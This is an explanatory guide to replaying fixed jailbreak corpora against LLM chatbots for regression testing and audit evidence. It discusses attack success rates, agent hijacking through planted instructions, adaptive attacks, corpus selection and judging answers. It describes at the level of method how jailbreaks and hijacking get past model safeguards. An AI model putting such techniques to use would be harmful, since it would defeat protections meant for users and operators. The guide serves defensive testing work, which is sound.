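# Replaying fixed jailbreak corpora as regression tests and audit evidence

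## What replaying a fixed jailbreak corpus is for

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make an AI system produce output its safeguards are meant to prevent. Teams that build products on large language models collect jailbreaks that have worked, and some keep them as a fixed corpus, a versioned list they resend word for word each time they change the product. A replay is one complete run of the list against one configuration of the product. Engineers use replays to decide whether a change can be released, and auditors receive the results as evidence of testing.

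A company might want to move its customer-support chatbot to a newer language model. Before the release, an engineer sends the company's 400 stored jailbreak prompts to the chatbot on the old model and then on the new one. An input filter screens each prompt. The model then reads the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions on tone, permitted topics and things to keep confidential, followed by the user's message. An output filter checks the answer before it reaches the customer. Filters like these, which sit outside the model and block or alter its inputs or outputs, are called guardrails. Finally, a judge, which may be a person, a simple rule or another language model working from written criteria, decides whether the answer broke the company's policy. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the judge counts as violations.

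Suppose the chatbot gave 12 violating answers on the old model (3%), which is the baseline, and gives 20 on the new one (5%). The engineer also needs to know which prompts changed, which the totals don't show. The new model might fix 7 of the 12 earlier failures but fail on 15 prompts that the old one withstood. Each of those 15 is a regression, a failure on a test that the system passed before a change. The engineer can list them individually only because both runs used the same prompts.

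*Jailbreaker* (Gupta, 2026) describes a testing tool from the security company SpecterOps, using a support assistant as the running example. A tester checks the assistant before launch, finds a suspicious response, and then runs the same set of unsafe requests before and after tightening the system prompt or adding a guardrail. Gupta attributes much of the difficulty to bookkeeping. Testers who paste prompts by hand forget which prompt produced which answer, or accidentally change the configuration between runs and lose the comparison.

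Companies often have little choice about when to retest. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) studied five OpenAI models in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* and noted that OpenAI had already scheduled four of them for retirement in 2024, which forced every product built on them to switch models. Providers also change a model without changing its name. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) cite Anthropic's report in *Test Before You Deploy* on three bugs that degraded Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025 with no change to the interface customers used. One of the bugs misrouted up to 16% of requests. According to Microsoft's *What is AI red teaming?*, even an edit to the system prompt is enough reason to retest, because nobody can predict its effect on the answers without testing.

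### Regression, documentation and discovery

A team can run jailbreak tests to detect a regression, document that testing took place, or discover failures that nobody has recorded yet. Software testers have long distinguished such aims. For example, ISTQB's *Certified Tester Foundation Level* syllabus (2024) has separate entries for finding defects, verifying compliance with contractual and legal requirements, and giving stakeholders the information they need to make decisions. One run can serve more than one aim, but the requirements for the prompts differ by aim.

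Detecting a regression requires comparing results between runs. If the attack success rate rises from 3% to 5% and both the prompts and the model changed, the engineer cannot tell which caused the rise. Keeping the prompts fixed rules out one explanation, and the judge and every part of the chatbot that the company did not mean to change should stay fixed for the same reason. The prompts need not represent every danger the chatbot faces, but their outcomes must be ones that could plausibly change. A prompt too crude to work on any current model can stay in the corpus for years without revealing a regression.

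For documentation, an outsider must be able to trace the prompts. An auditor wants to know which version of the list the company used, on what date, against which configuration, and what the chatbot answered. A frozen list lets the auditor repeat the run and prevents the company from quietly picking easier prompts after seeing how the new model behaves. The list's content matters more for documentation than for regression detection, because a record of 400 prompts about one harm documents very little about any other. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, combines the two uses in one run. In a clinical research platform, a new model version, an edited prompt template or an updated document collection can each change an assistant's behaviour without any change to the surrounding code, so Zhou wants a regression suite that catches such changes and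 also leaves test records for an audit. These records show that a test was run, but further argument is needed for assurance, meaning justified confidence that the system has a stated property.

Discovery needs prompts that nobody has tried on the system, and preferably prompts that change in response to its answers. Attacks revised in this way are adaptive attacks. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority gives an example close to the case above in IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). The testing company Prism Eval examined AskMax, the customer-service chatbot of Changi Airport, with a program that wrote adversarial prompts, scored the chatbot's replies and refined the prompts accordingly, across six categories of unwanted behaviour. People can do the same work in large numbers. In a public contest described in CAISI's *Insights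 into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models and succeeded at least once against every one of them. (CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.)

Freezing the prompts would defeat the purpose of either exercise. Conversely, if a program writes new attacks for each version of a chatbot, the engineer can't compare the success rates directly, because the old and new models were tested with different attacks.

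Lengthening a fixed list helps discovery less than one might expect. IMDA estimates that detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts per risk category, which looks too low. If each randomly drawn prompt has an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of exposing the failure, the probability of seeing it at least once in n prompts is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ. That is about 63% for 10,000 prompts, and reaching 99.99% takes about 92,000. For the company's 400 prompts, the probability is about 4%. Replaying them next month adds little to that figure, because only the randomness in the model's answers is new.

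### Regression testing and the pesticide paradox

Replaying old tests comes from ordinary software, where fixing one part often breaks another. ISTQB distinguishes confirmation testing, which checks that a fix worked, from regression testing, which checks that a change did no harm elsewhere. In the chatbot case, the 7 failures that vanished belong to confirmation and the 15 that appeared belong to regression. Meyer, in *Seven Principles of Software Testing* (2008), uses "regression" more narrowly, for corrected faults that come back, and therefore requires every failed execution to yield a test case that stays in the suite permanently. A corpus built from jailbreaks that once worked follows that rule closely.

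Meyer also argues that a passed test is relevant to quality only if the same test failed before, because it then shows that the failure is gone. Otherwise, Edsger Dijkstra's maxim applies, that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

Boris Beizer's *Software Testing Techniques* (1990) gives the best-known account of how repeated use affects a test suite. Its "pesticide paradox" is that every method of preventing or finding bugs "leaves a residue of subtler bugs" that the method cannot catch. It follows that test suites wear out. Beizer's explanation is that programmers who get feedback on their bugs change their habits and stop making the mistakes the suite detects, so better feedback wears the suite out faster. Beizer grants that the software does improve along the way.

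Later retellings shifted the emphasis. The Google Testing Blog (2009) describes surviving bugs that "grow immune", as insects do in a field sprayed too often with one poison, and warns that a long run of passes gives a "false sense of thoroughness". It recommends varying the order of tests, the data and the environment, which helps testers discover new bugs but makes before-and-after comparisons less reliable. ISTQB keeps "tests wear out" as a general principle but names automated regression testing as a case where repetition is useful. The exception makes sense because a regression test is meant to catch old failures that return, and repeating the test doesn't make it worse at catching them.

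Beizer's version is more useful for jailbreaks because it attributes the tests' declining effectiveness to the feedback developers get from them. Developers who see which of the 400 prompts got through will work on those prompts. A programmer who changes a habit prevents a whole class of mistakes, but a filter rule that matches the wording of a stored prompt may stop only that prompt. This is one way scores can improve without the system becoming safer.

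### Variable answers and attackers who adapt

Regression testing carries over only partly from software to language models. A conventional program should return the same output for the same input, so a single failed test points to a bug. Ma and colleagues tested how well this holds for language models by having five OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023 label online comments as toxic or non-toxic, using four differently worded prompts. They treated every pair of models as a possible update. Across the updates, 10.9% of individual answers went from right to wrong. In 87.9% of the cases where an update improved overall accuracy, at least one previously correct answer became wrong. Random variation does not fully explain these regressions, since 63.8% of them occurred on comments that the model labeled the same way in all 20 repeated runs.

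Ma and colleagues conclude that a single flipped answer should not count as a failed test, and that testers should set thresholds for groups of similar cases. They tested old models on a classification task, so the 10.9% is weak evidence about jailbreaks today. Group thresholds are also not enough for safety work, because one newly leaked customer record may matter more than a small improvement in the average. An engineer would want to read all 15 new failures, whatever the group totals.

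Results also vary from run to run. Chishti and colleagues sent 25 coding and formatting prompts to several Claude models three to five times each and found that some responses passed every check in one run and failed in another. With attacks, repeated attempts make success more likely. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), testers planted malicious instructions in data that an AI agent would read, a technique called agent hijacking. Across five harmful tasks, the average success rate was 57% on one attempt and 80% when the testers tried each attack 25 times. A replay that sends each prompt once therefore understates what a patient attacker could achieve, at least where retrying is easy.

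The image of bugs growing immune fits ordinary software only loosely, because the subtle bugs that survive testing do not change in response to it. Jailbreak authors, however, rewrite their prompts when the old ones stop working. When CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new hijacking attacks specifically for an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate rose from 11% for the strongest existing attack to 81% for the strongest new one.

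Software testers also have ways to argue that a suite covers a program's possible inputs. They can divide the inputs into classes that the program should treat alike and test each class, or concentrate on values at the boundaries. Chishti and colleagues point out that natural-language prompts have no established equivalent, and that their own hand-written suite has no guarantee of coverage. The 400 jailbreaks have no such guarantee either, since nobody can say what fraction of possible attacks they represent.

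### Benchmarking known harms and red teaming for new ones

Practitioners describe much of this as the difference between benchmarking and red teaming. A benchmark gives a system a standard set of prompts and scores the answers by fixed criteria, so a fixed jailbreak corpus is a benchmark, usually a private one. Red teaming is open-ended probing for weaknesses by people or attack programs.

Microsoft's guidance for customers, *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications*, describes red teaming as a way to identify harms and "not a replacement for systematic measurement". Under this guidance, testers first explore freely, then list the harms they found. Only after that does the team measure how often those harms occur and whether the countermeasures work. Reports should keep red-teaming findings separate from measurements, because readers may take a few striking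 examples as a sign of how common a harm is. Ten successful jailbreaks from a week of red teaming do not establish a rate, because the attempts were not sampled in a way that would support one. Microsoft says its own AI Red Team passes each issue it finds to a separate Responsible AI Measurement Team, which assesses how serious the threat is.

IMDA makes a similar division. It considers static tests suitable for "known knowns", including common jailbreaking techniques, and red teaming suitable for undiscovered techniques and attacks that unfold over a long conversation. It is more permissive than Microsoft in accepting red teaming as an alternative for organisations that lack the resources to build a benchmark. That seems reasonable for a first look at a new product, but it would leave the company in the chatbot case without a baseline for telling whether the new model is worse than the old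 one.

Many teams both replay a fixed corpus and do red teaming. Over 30 companies took part in Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which tested real applications. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that testers in the pilot relied mostly on test sets built for the particular use, and that many added adversarial red teaming or simulation for unusual cases. Findings move mainly from red teaming into the corpus. Microsoft asks its red teamers to record the date, the exact input, the output and, where available, an identifier that lets someone reproduce the result. A team can add a finding recorded that way to the corpus and check for it at every later release.

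## Choosing, freezing and renewing the prompts

A corpus built only from red-team findings would cover only what the testers happened to try. A product team can balance it with public jailbreaks, cases from the product's own domain, and benign controls, which are harmless prompts that reveal whether the system has begun to refuse too much.

Prompts that caused past failures should still come first, because each has already worked against this product with its system prompt and guardrails. Public jailbreaks include some attacks the testers missed and take almost no effort to collect. However, many of them ask for general harms such as weapons or malware. A customer-support chatbot is more likely to embarrass its owner by disclosing another customer's order or promising a refund that doesn't exist, and the company has to write the prompts that test for those failures itself.

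Zhou's clinical research assistant should explain the software and decline to diagnose, so the tests include requests for diagnoses and treatment advice that a general-purpose chatbot might reasonably answer. To test for privacy leaks, Zhou plants fictitious names and record numbers in the test documents and checks whether they appear in answers. A simple text search can find these leaks, which harm nobody because the data is invented. A support chatbot's test environment could include invented customers in the same way.

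Storing the plain version of each harmful request next to its jailbreak also helps. If the plain request already gets the unsafe answer, the jailbreak has not created a new failure, as Gupta points out. The pairing can also expose a misleadingly good score. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, ran 16 attacks that rewrite harmful requests against five small open models. In 20.3% of cases, a model answered the plain request harmfully but gave no harmful answer to the rewritten one, sometimes because it could not understand the rewriting. Ministral-8B answered 55.2% of the plain requests harmfully but, on average, only 24.8% of the rewritten ones, so replaying the rewritten prompts alone would have made it look much safer than it was.

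A chatbot can improve its jailbreak score simply by refusing more of everything, and benign controls guard against mistaking this for improved safety. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests on two of the benchmarks tended to do badly on a third, which consists of harmless requests that look harmful (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77).

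Look-alikes of this kind belong in the corpus, and so do ordinary customer questions, because a guardrail can ruin an answer without refusing. One defence that Hong and colleagues tested reconstructs each prompt before the model sees it. On one set of harmless writing tasks, it reduced the share of instructions that models followed by about 50 percentage points, while refusals rose by less than 5 points. The judge should check whether each of these harmless prompts got a useful answer, and the team should report the result separately from the attack success rate.

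### Zhou's frozen suite for regulated software

Zhou proposes a compact "frozen regression suite" that combines previously observed failures with important cases from the factual, policy, privacy and bias tests. The suite runs automatically after changes to the model, prompt template or documents, and when the company switches provider or changes how the system ranks retrieved documents.

After each run, the team compares the new outputs with the baseline under the original pass criteria. Zhou's rule is to compare constraints and ignore wording. Suppose the old assistant declined a dosage question in one sentence, and the new one declines it in three and suggests asking a doctor. The texts share almost no words, but both satisfy the constraint that the assistant must not give dosage advice. An answer that repeats the old refusal word for word and then adds a dose breaches that constraint.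 Someone therefore has to write a constraint for every stored prompt. That takes longer than saving the old answer, but the constraint stays usable when a new model phrases everything differently.

Zhou would also match the testing to the change, running the full suite plus red teaming for a new provider or a wider feature scope, while a minor prompt edit might need only part of the suite. Running only part of the suite is risky for jailbreaks because the effect of a system-prompt edit is hard to predict, and it saves little because a few hundred prompts are cheap to send. Zhou also leaves guardrails off the list of triggers and covers them with unit tests, which check a filter on its own whenever the code changes. A unit test can show that a loosened filter now lets a prompt through, but a full replay is needed to see how the model responds to that prompt.

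Zhou acknowledges that nobody has evaluated the framework across organisations. It also sets no numerical thresholds. It reads as a careful design by someone who has tested such a product, but there is no evidence yet that the framework reduces incidents.

### Which prompts can register a change

A prompt that every version of the chatbot refuses adds the same zero to every score, and one that every version fails adds the same one. Neither helps the engineer tell two versions apart. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, makes this idea precise. It treats models as test-takers and prompts as exam questions. In the form that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use, the probability of a safe answer is

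P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's tendency to answer safely, b is the difficulty of the prompt, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates safer models from less safe ones. The information a prompt gives about θ is a²P(1 − P). This is largest when P is one half and shrinks towards zero as P approaches 0 or 1.

Suppose the prompts have a = 1 and a change lowers θ by 0.5. The chatbot now fails 62% of the time on a prompt it used to fail half the time, and 1.6% of the time on a prompt it used to fail 1% of the time. The engineer would expect about 12 more violations from 100 prompts of the first kind, but less than one more from 100 of the second. Detecting the change equally well against random variation would take about 1,900 prompts of the second kind.

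Many prompts in real benchmarks give the same result for most models. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested 77 models on 1,000 human-written adversarial dialogues, and 67 scored above 95%. Successive versions of one product usually differ much less than models from different developers, so a company should expect even more of its prompts to give the same result every time.

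Both research groups show that short, fixed tests can stand in for long ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose 25 prompts to measure how strictly a model refuses. On models not used to choose them, these prompts predicted full benchmark scores with a typical error of 0.047 on a 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.062 for random sets of 25. Spagliardi and colleagues found that 38 well-chosen prompts from a benchmark of 5,694 ranked models in almost the same order as the full benchmark, with a rank correlation of 0.95.

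Careful selection explains only part of the result, because 38 random prompts from the same benchmark reached 0.93. On HarmBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, 17 random prompts out of 400 did as well as prompts chosen for how informative they were. Selection helps most when the test is very small. For a corpus of a few hundred prompts, removing near-duplicates and prompts that never work probably brings most of the benefit, because large collections are repetitive.

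A team should limit this pruning. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that a prompt's difficulty and discrimination are relative to the models tested. A prompt that is uninformative about today's versions may still be informative about the next one. This matters most for prompts that exposed failures the company has since fixed. The product now resists them every time, but they have broken it before, unlike prompts that have never worked on anything. The company can keep them as alarms, along with a few prompts whose success would be disastrous. It should count the alarms separately so that they don't dilute the attack success rate.

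### Why 445,752 prompts are too many

JailbreakDB, which Hong and colleagues assembled from published datasets, takes the opposite approach. It holds 445,752 jailbreak entries from 48 sources and 1,094,122 benign prompts from 14. Each entry has five fields: the system prompt, the user prompt, a label for jailbreak or benign, the source, and a marker for whether the prompt uses an evasion tactic. Some entries labeled as jailbreaks are plain harmful requests with no evasion tactic, and the last field identifies these. No field records which models a prompt has worked on, or when.

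For their main experiment, Hong and colleagues used 100 harmful requests from three smaller benchmarks instead of JailbreakDB, and chose them by a preliminary test. Half were requests that models often answered even without an attack, which tested the defences, and half were requests that models usually refused, which tested the attacks. Running them through 1,662 combinations of model, attack and defence produced 166,200 answers. Using all of JailbreakDB in the same design would have produced about 741 million.

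A company testing one chatbot has a smaller version of the same problem. If 1% of results change between two releases, the engineer has 4 answers to read with a corpus of 400 prompts and about 4,460 with JailbreakDB. Nobody will read 4,460 answers, so the engineer would have to rely on the total, which can hide a single important answer. JailbreakDB is more useful as a source of samples. The engineer can take a few thousand entries marked as using a tactic, remove near-duplicates, send the rest to the current chatbot and one or two older versions, and keep those that worked at least once or gave different results.

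If an engineer keeps only the prompts that succeed in a screening run, the screening results will overstate how often those prompts work. Suppose 200 candidates each have a 10% chance of succeeding on any attempt. About 20 will succeed in screening and be kept, but only about 2 of those will succeed in the next replay, even though the chatbot hasn't changed. If the screening run served as the baseline, the company would report a 90% improvement. Discarding the screening results and recording the baseline in a fresh run avoids this error.

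### Freezing a version

Gupta describes how prompt lists become scattered in practice, with one tester keeping a file, a colleague keeping another, and a third person relying on a few scripts. Freezing replaces these with one numbered release that nobody edits. Even a spelling correction waits for the next version, because the misspelling may be part of why the prompt works.

The frozen file should contain everything the chatbot receives in each test, including earlier conversation turns and any attached document. Each case also needs a permanent identifier, its source, the date the jailbreak last worked, the type of harm and the constraint that a safe answer must satisfy. The identifiers let the engineer match results prompt by prompt. Hong and colleagues used them to compare the same request in its plain, attacked and defended forms.

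The team then computes a hash of the file, a short string that changes if even one character of the file does. Every replay record includes the version number and the hash. An auditor who receives the file can recompute the hash and check it against the record. A match rules out later edits to the list, but the auditor needs the stored answers and logs to check that the company ran the prompts.

A change log lists every addition and removal with a date, a reason and the approver's name. Removals need the most scrutiny, since they can change the score on their own. If the chatbot fails 20 of 400 prompts and someone deletes 6 of those 20, the attack success rate drops from 5% to 3.6% with no change to the chatbot. A prompt that the chatbot repeatedly fails is worth keeping. Acceptable reasons for removal include duplication, a feature the product no longer has, a policy that now permits the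 answer, and a constraint so vague that judges cannot agree on it.

Access rules have to address two risks. The first is that working jailbreaks can help attackers. Nobody can take them back once they are public, so *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) treats every disclosure decision as irreversible. The second is that developers will tune the chatbot to the prompts they can read. Public prompts let outsiders repeat the test and compare products, but developers may have trained on them. Held-out prompts, which the developers never see, avoid most of this problem, but outsiders have to trust whoever holds them.

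A company can use both open and held-out prompts. It might let developers read 300 of its 400 prompts and give the other 100 to someone outside the development team, who reports only the scores and the types of harm. If a held-out prompt reveals a serious failure, the developers need to read it to fix the problem. The company can then move that prompt to the open set and replace it in the next version. If the chatbot runs on another company's model, each replay sends the held-out prompts to that company's servers, so the contract should specify whether the provider may keep them or train on them.

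### Renewing the corpus and linking the scores

A frozen corpus gradually becomes less representative of current attacks. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) compares a good security benchmark to a consumer price index, whose basket of goods changes as people buy different things. Its example is a benchmark released in 2024 that lacks the kinds of vulnerability common by 2026. The analogy also suggests a way to switch from an old corpus to a new one, since statisticians can price the old and new baskets in the same month and use the overlap to join the two series.

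To renew the corpus, the team first looks for new jailbreaks. In Zhou's process, it then sorts the findings and turns some of them into reproducible tests. For a jailbreak corpus, this means sending each finding several times to see how often it works, checking whether the corpus already has an equivalent, and writing the constraint. The team adds the new case to a queue and leaves the current version unchanged. On a planned schedule, perhaps every six months, it releases a new version that adds the queued cases and retires some old ones. It then runs the old and new versions on the same chatbot, with the same settings and judge.

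The following figures are invented. In the case from the previous section, the chatbot on its new model fails 20 of the 400 prompts in version 1. To make version 2, the company retires 100 prompts that have never worked, keeps the other 300, and adds 100 from recent red teaming. It runs both versions on this chatbot. Some months later it replaces the model again and runs version 2, along with the retired prompts as a check.

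| Violations | 300 kept prompts | 100 retired prompts | 100 new prompts | Version 1 (kept + retired) | Version 2 (kept + new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 20 | 0 | 28 | 20 of 400 (5%) | 48 of 400 (12%) |
| Next model | 14 | 2 | 22 | 16 of 400 (4%) | 36 of 400 (9%) |

Without the overlapping run, the company would have only the current model's 5% on version 1 and the next model's 9% on version 2, and the next model would look much worse. The overlapping run shows that the current model scores 12% on version 2, so the harder prompts alone raised its score from 5% to 12%. The next model's 9% on the same prompts is a reduction of one quarter. To continue the old series, the company can apply that reduction to the old score: 5% × 9/12 = 3.75%.

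The linked figure is an estimate that assumes a change affects the old and new prompts in the same proportion. Subtracting the 3-point difference instead would give 2%. The retired prompts show that the true version 1 score is 4%, so the proportional method came close here, but it may not next time. A trend chart can use linked scores if it marks where the version changed. For a release decision, the 300 kept prompts are safer evidence because their scores need no conversion. Violations on them fell from 20 to 14.

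The company could run this check only because it had archived the retired prompts. Two of them now work for the first time. They might depend on an ability that the earlier models lacked, such as following a complicated instruction, or they might have succeeded by chance. The team should repeat them and consider restoring them. Keeping an archive costs little, and rerunning its prompts once a year, or after a major change of model, would catch such cases. The archive also lets an auditor reconstruct any old result.

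Item response theory is a more elegant link because its estimates of θ stay on one scale even when models answer different prompts. But it needs far more data than one company's releases can supply. Even with their large set of models, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a standard fit unstable. When they fitted two halves of the models separately, the 25 HarmBench prompts with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 38% of that discrimination in the other. Statistical corrections raised this to 76%. A company with four versions of a chatbot cannot make these estimates and should use the overlapping run.

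### Jailbreak Distillation

Writing a hundred good prompts by hand for every new version is slow. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) automates the job by running existing attack programs against a few small models and freezing the most successful prompts into a list that can test any other model.

They started with 200 plain harmful requests from HarmBench, which they call seed goals. Four published attack programs rewrote these requests while attacking four "development models", the small open models Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and OLMo 2 7B. All the rewritten prompts became candidates. They used another language model as the judge to count how many development models each candidate broke, and a selection rule then picked 500 prompts. They built a second set for longer conversations in the same way, with four other attack programs.

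The RankBySuccess selection rule takes the 500 prompts that broke the most development models. BestPerGoal goes through the seed goals in turn, each time adding the prompt that breaks the most models not yet broken on that goal, until it has 500. CombinedSelection takes the best prompt for each goal and fills the remaining 300 places by overall success. For comparison, the researchers also drew 500 prompts from the pool at random.

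They tested the lists on ten models that had not been used to build them, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. Besides the average attack success rate, they measured "separability", the share of the 45 pairs of models whose 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. The results for the single-prompt lists were as follows.

| List | Average attack success rate | Pairs of models told apart | Seed goals covered |
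|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench requests, not rewritten | 18.4% | 75.6% | 100% |
| Random choice from the pool | 53.1% | 86.7% | 95% |
| RankBySuccess | 81.8% | 71.1% | 77.5% |
| BestPerGoal | 73.3% | 84.4% | 100% |
| CombinedSelection | 80.3% | 75.6% | 100% |

The prompts carry over to models outside the development group. In a wider test of the RankBySuccess list, all 13 held-out models had attack success rates above 60%, and 10 were more vulnerable than the development models were on average. The list succeeded only 7% of the time against a model from the main comparison that was not among those 13, a version of Llama 3 8B with "circuit breakers", a defence built into the model's internal representations. A fixed set chosen on ordinary models can have almost no effect on a model with an unusual defence, and the low score does not measure how well that model would resist attacks written for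 it.

To renew the prompts, a team adds a new attack program or development model, enlarges the pool and runs the selection again. Zhang and colleagues built a replacement list that shared no prompts with the original and compared how the two lists ranked the ten models. The rank correlation was 0.822, so the lists disagreed on the order of 4 of the 45 pairs of models. That is good enough for ranking models, but a company that tracks its own attack success rate still needs an overlapping run of both lists, because similar rankings can come with quite different rates. Renewal takes little human effort but a lot of computing. One of the attack programs would have needed more than seven days on a high-end graphics processor even at half its original search budget, so the researchers cut the budget further.

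BestPerGoal suits regression testing better than RankBySuccess. It covers all 200 seed goals and distinguished only one pair of models fewer than the random list did. RankBySuccess favours prompts that break every development model, and it distinguished the fewest pairs. It also left out 45 of the goals, presumably those on which the development models were hardest to break, so a product could get worse on any of them without affecting the score.

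The choice of development models introduces a less visible bias. Zhang and colleagues checked whether their lists were unfair to relatives of those models and found little sign that they were. When they rebuilt the list without the Llama models, the success rate against the much larger Llama 3.1 70B fell only from 93.8% to 93.6%. However, all four development models are small, and every rebuilt list still relied on small models. Hong and colleagues' results suggest that small models often fail to follow heavily rewritten requests. Selecting prompts on small models would discard those that only a more capable model can understand, which could be the most relevant prompts for a product that runs on a more capable model.

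A company could reduce this bias by using earlier versions of its own chatbot, with their guardrails, as development models. The list would then favour weaknesses that the product has had, although it would still provide little information about new ones. Zhang and colleagues did not measure excessive refusal and worked only in English, so the company would also need to add its own benign controls and any tests in other languages. They present the method as a complement to red teaming.

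## Running the replay and scoring the answers

Before sending any prompts, the engineer records everything else that could affect the answers. For the support chatbot, these are the model identifier, the full system prompt, each guardrail's version and thresholds, the tools the model can call, the documents it can search and the sampling settings. To measure one change, the engineer pins the rest, keeping it identical in both runs. If a release brings both a new model and a new system prompt, *AI Assurance* (2026) recommends testing each change separately before testing them together. That takes four replays: the old configuration, the new model alone, the new prompt alone, and both together.

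The main sampling setting is temperature, which controls how often a model picks something other than its most likely next token (a token is a word or part of a word). The replay should use the production temperature because that is what customers get, although a temperature of zero would make runs more alike. Even at zero, a hosted model's answers can vary. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks and found that the next-token probabilities kept fluctuating. One reason is that servers process several customers' requests together, and the mix slightly affects the arithmetic.

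### What a model name fixes

Some model names refer to one fixed version, while others are aliases that a provider can point at a different model. For example, OpenAI's *Changelog* shows that requests for gpt-5.6 go to gpt-5.6-sol. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each identifier from the Claude 4.6 generation onwards refers to one fixed model, even though it has no date. The older short name claude-sonnet-4-5 points to the most recent dated version. The engineer should use the most specific name available and store any model name returned with the answer.

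Parts of a service can change even when the model's name stays fixed. Anthropic keeps a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, constant for each identifier. But it may update the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic around the model, and it calls such updates the most likely cause when a stable model starts to behave differently. A new safety classifier could affect the results of a jailbreak test as much as a new model.

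How OpenAI labels model versions varies by model. *GPT-6 Astra* describes snapshots as a way to "lock in a specific version", but the only snapshot it lists has no date. In May 2026, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.5 Instant under the same name in ChatGPT and the API.

To look for unannounced changes, Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 endpoints (each is one model as served by one provider) from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They asked for a single token each time and compared the probabilities between neighbouring 24-hour windows. They found 37 suspected changes at seven providers, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. The rate ranged from zero at OpenAI to 2.2 per endpoint per year at Fireworks. Two of the providers they asked, Lambda and Nebius, declined to give details, and two others did not reply.

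No outside record could confirm these changes, so they remain suspected, and some may not have affected safety. The method can also miss changes that do affect safety. An innocuous "x" would not trigger a safety classifier, so the probabilities returned for it could stay the same even if the provider replaced the classifier. Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned the probabilities.

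Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Choosing an open-weight model therefore doesn't guarantee that it will stay the same if another company hosts it. A company that runs its own copy can keep the weights, software and hardware fixed, but this is a lot of work for a support chatbot.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists several ways a provider might change a deployed model, including further training, compression and changes to its system prompt. The customer usually cannot tell which change was made. The best protection is to alternate between the old and new configurations during the same hours, so that a change by the provider is likely to affect both. A comparison with a baseline from six months ago lacks this protection, but it is sometimes the only one left because providers retire models. For example,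 OpenAI marked several model identifiers for shutdown in July and August 2026.

### Sending the prompts and storing the transcripts

Because the chatbot's answers vary, the engineer sends each prompt several times, in a new conversation each time. The next section covers how many repeats are enough, which depends on the size of the change the company wants to detect. The engineer should label timeouts and other technical errors separately and retry those requests. If a tenth of the requests time out at random and the script counts them as safe, an attack success rate of 5% appears as 4.5%.

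Each stored transcript should contain the exact text sent, the whole answer, any tool calls, the time, the model name and each guardrail's decision. It should also record whether the answer hit a length limit, because a judge may pass an answer that was cut off just before the harmful part, and raising the limit later would then look like a regression. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar list of records for auditors, including a hashed log of prompts, answers, timestamps and model versions, and a separate record of the judge's configuration.

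Gupta's testing tool saves settings for the target (the system under test) separately from those for the judge, so an engineer can replace the judge without accidentally changing the target's configuration.

### Recording which layer stopped each attempt

The attack success rate does not show whether the input filter, the model or the output filter stopped an attempt. Here is an invented breakdown of the two runs from the chatbot case, counting one answer per prompt.

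| Outcome | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter blocked the prompt | 250 | 250 |
| Model gave a safe answer | 120 | 118 |
| Output filter blocked a violating answer | 18 | 12 |
| Violating answer reached the customer | 12 | 20 |

The attack success rate rose from 3% to 5%, mostly because the output filter caught fewer violating answers. The old model wrote 30 violating answers and the new model wrote 32, but the filter caught 18 of the 30 and only 12 of the 32. The new model may phrase things in a way that the filter does not recognise. The company may be able to fix this by adjusting the filter and keeping the new model.

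The table also shows that 250 of the 400 prompts never reached either model, so the replay didn't test how the new model would handle them if someone later loosened the input filter. A second replay could test this in an environment where the filters record their decisions but block nothing.

Some layers belong to the provider. According to the cost-management company Finout, Claude Fable 5 had classifiers that sent certain requests to Claude Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions. A jailbreak corpus probably triggers such classifiers far more often than ordinary traffic. Unless the transcripts show which model answered, the engineer could attribute one model's refusals to another.

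### How a judge decides

A text search is enough to find answers containing the invented customer records planted in test documents, but most answers need a judge that can interpret them. Early jailbreak studies often searched for stock refusal phrases and counted every other answer as a successful jailbreak. This method counts confused or useless answers as violations and misses an answer that apologises before giving the customer's address.

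More recent studies usually use a language model to judge the answers. The judge in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* first checks for a refusal and decodes any disguised text. It then gives each answer two scores from 0 to 2. "Legitimization" measures how far the answer treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and "enablement" measures how much it helps someone carry it out. In most categories, a 2 on either scale makes the answer a violation. For example, an answer that condemns a crime but gives usable instructions is a violation because it scores 0 for legitimization but 2 for enablement.

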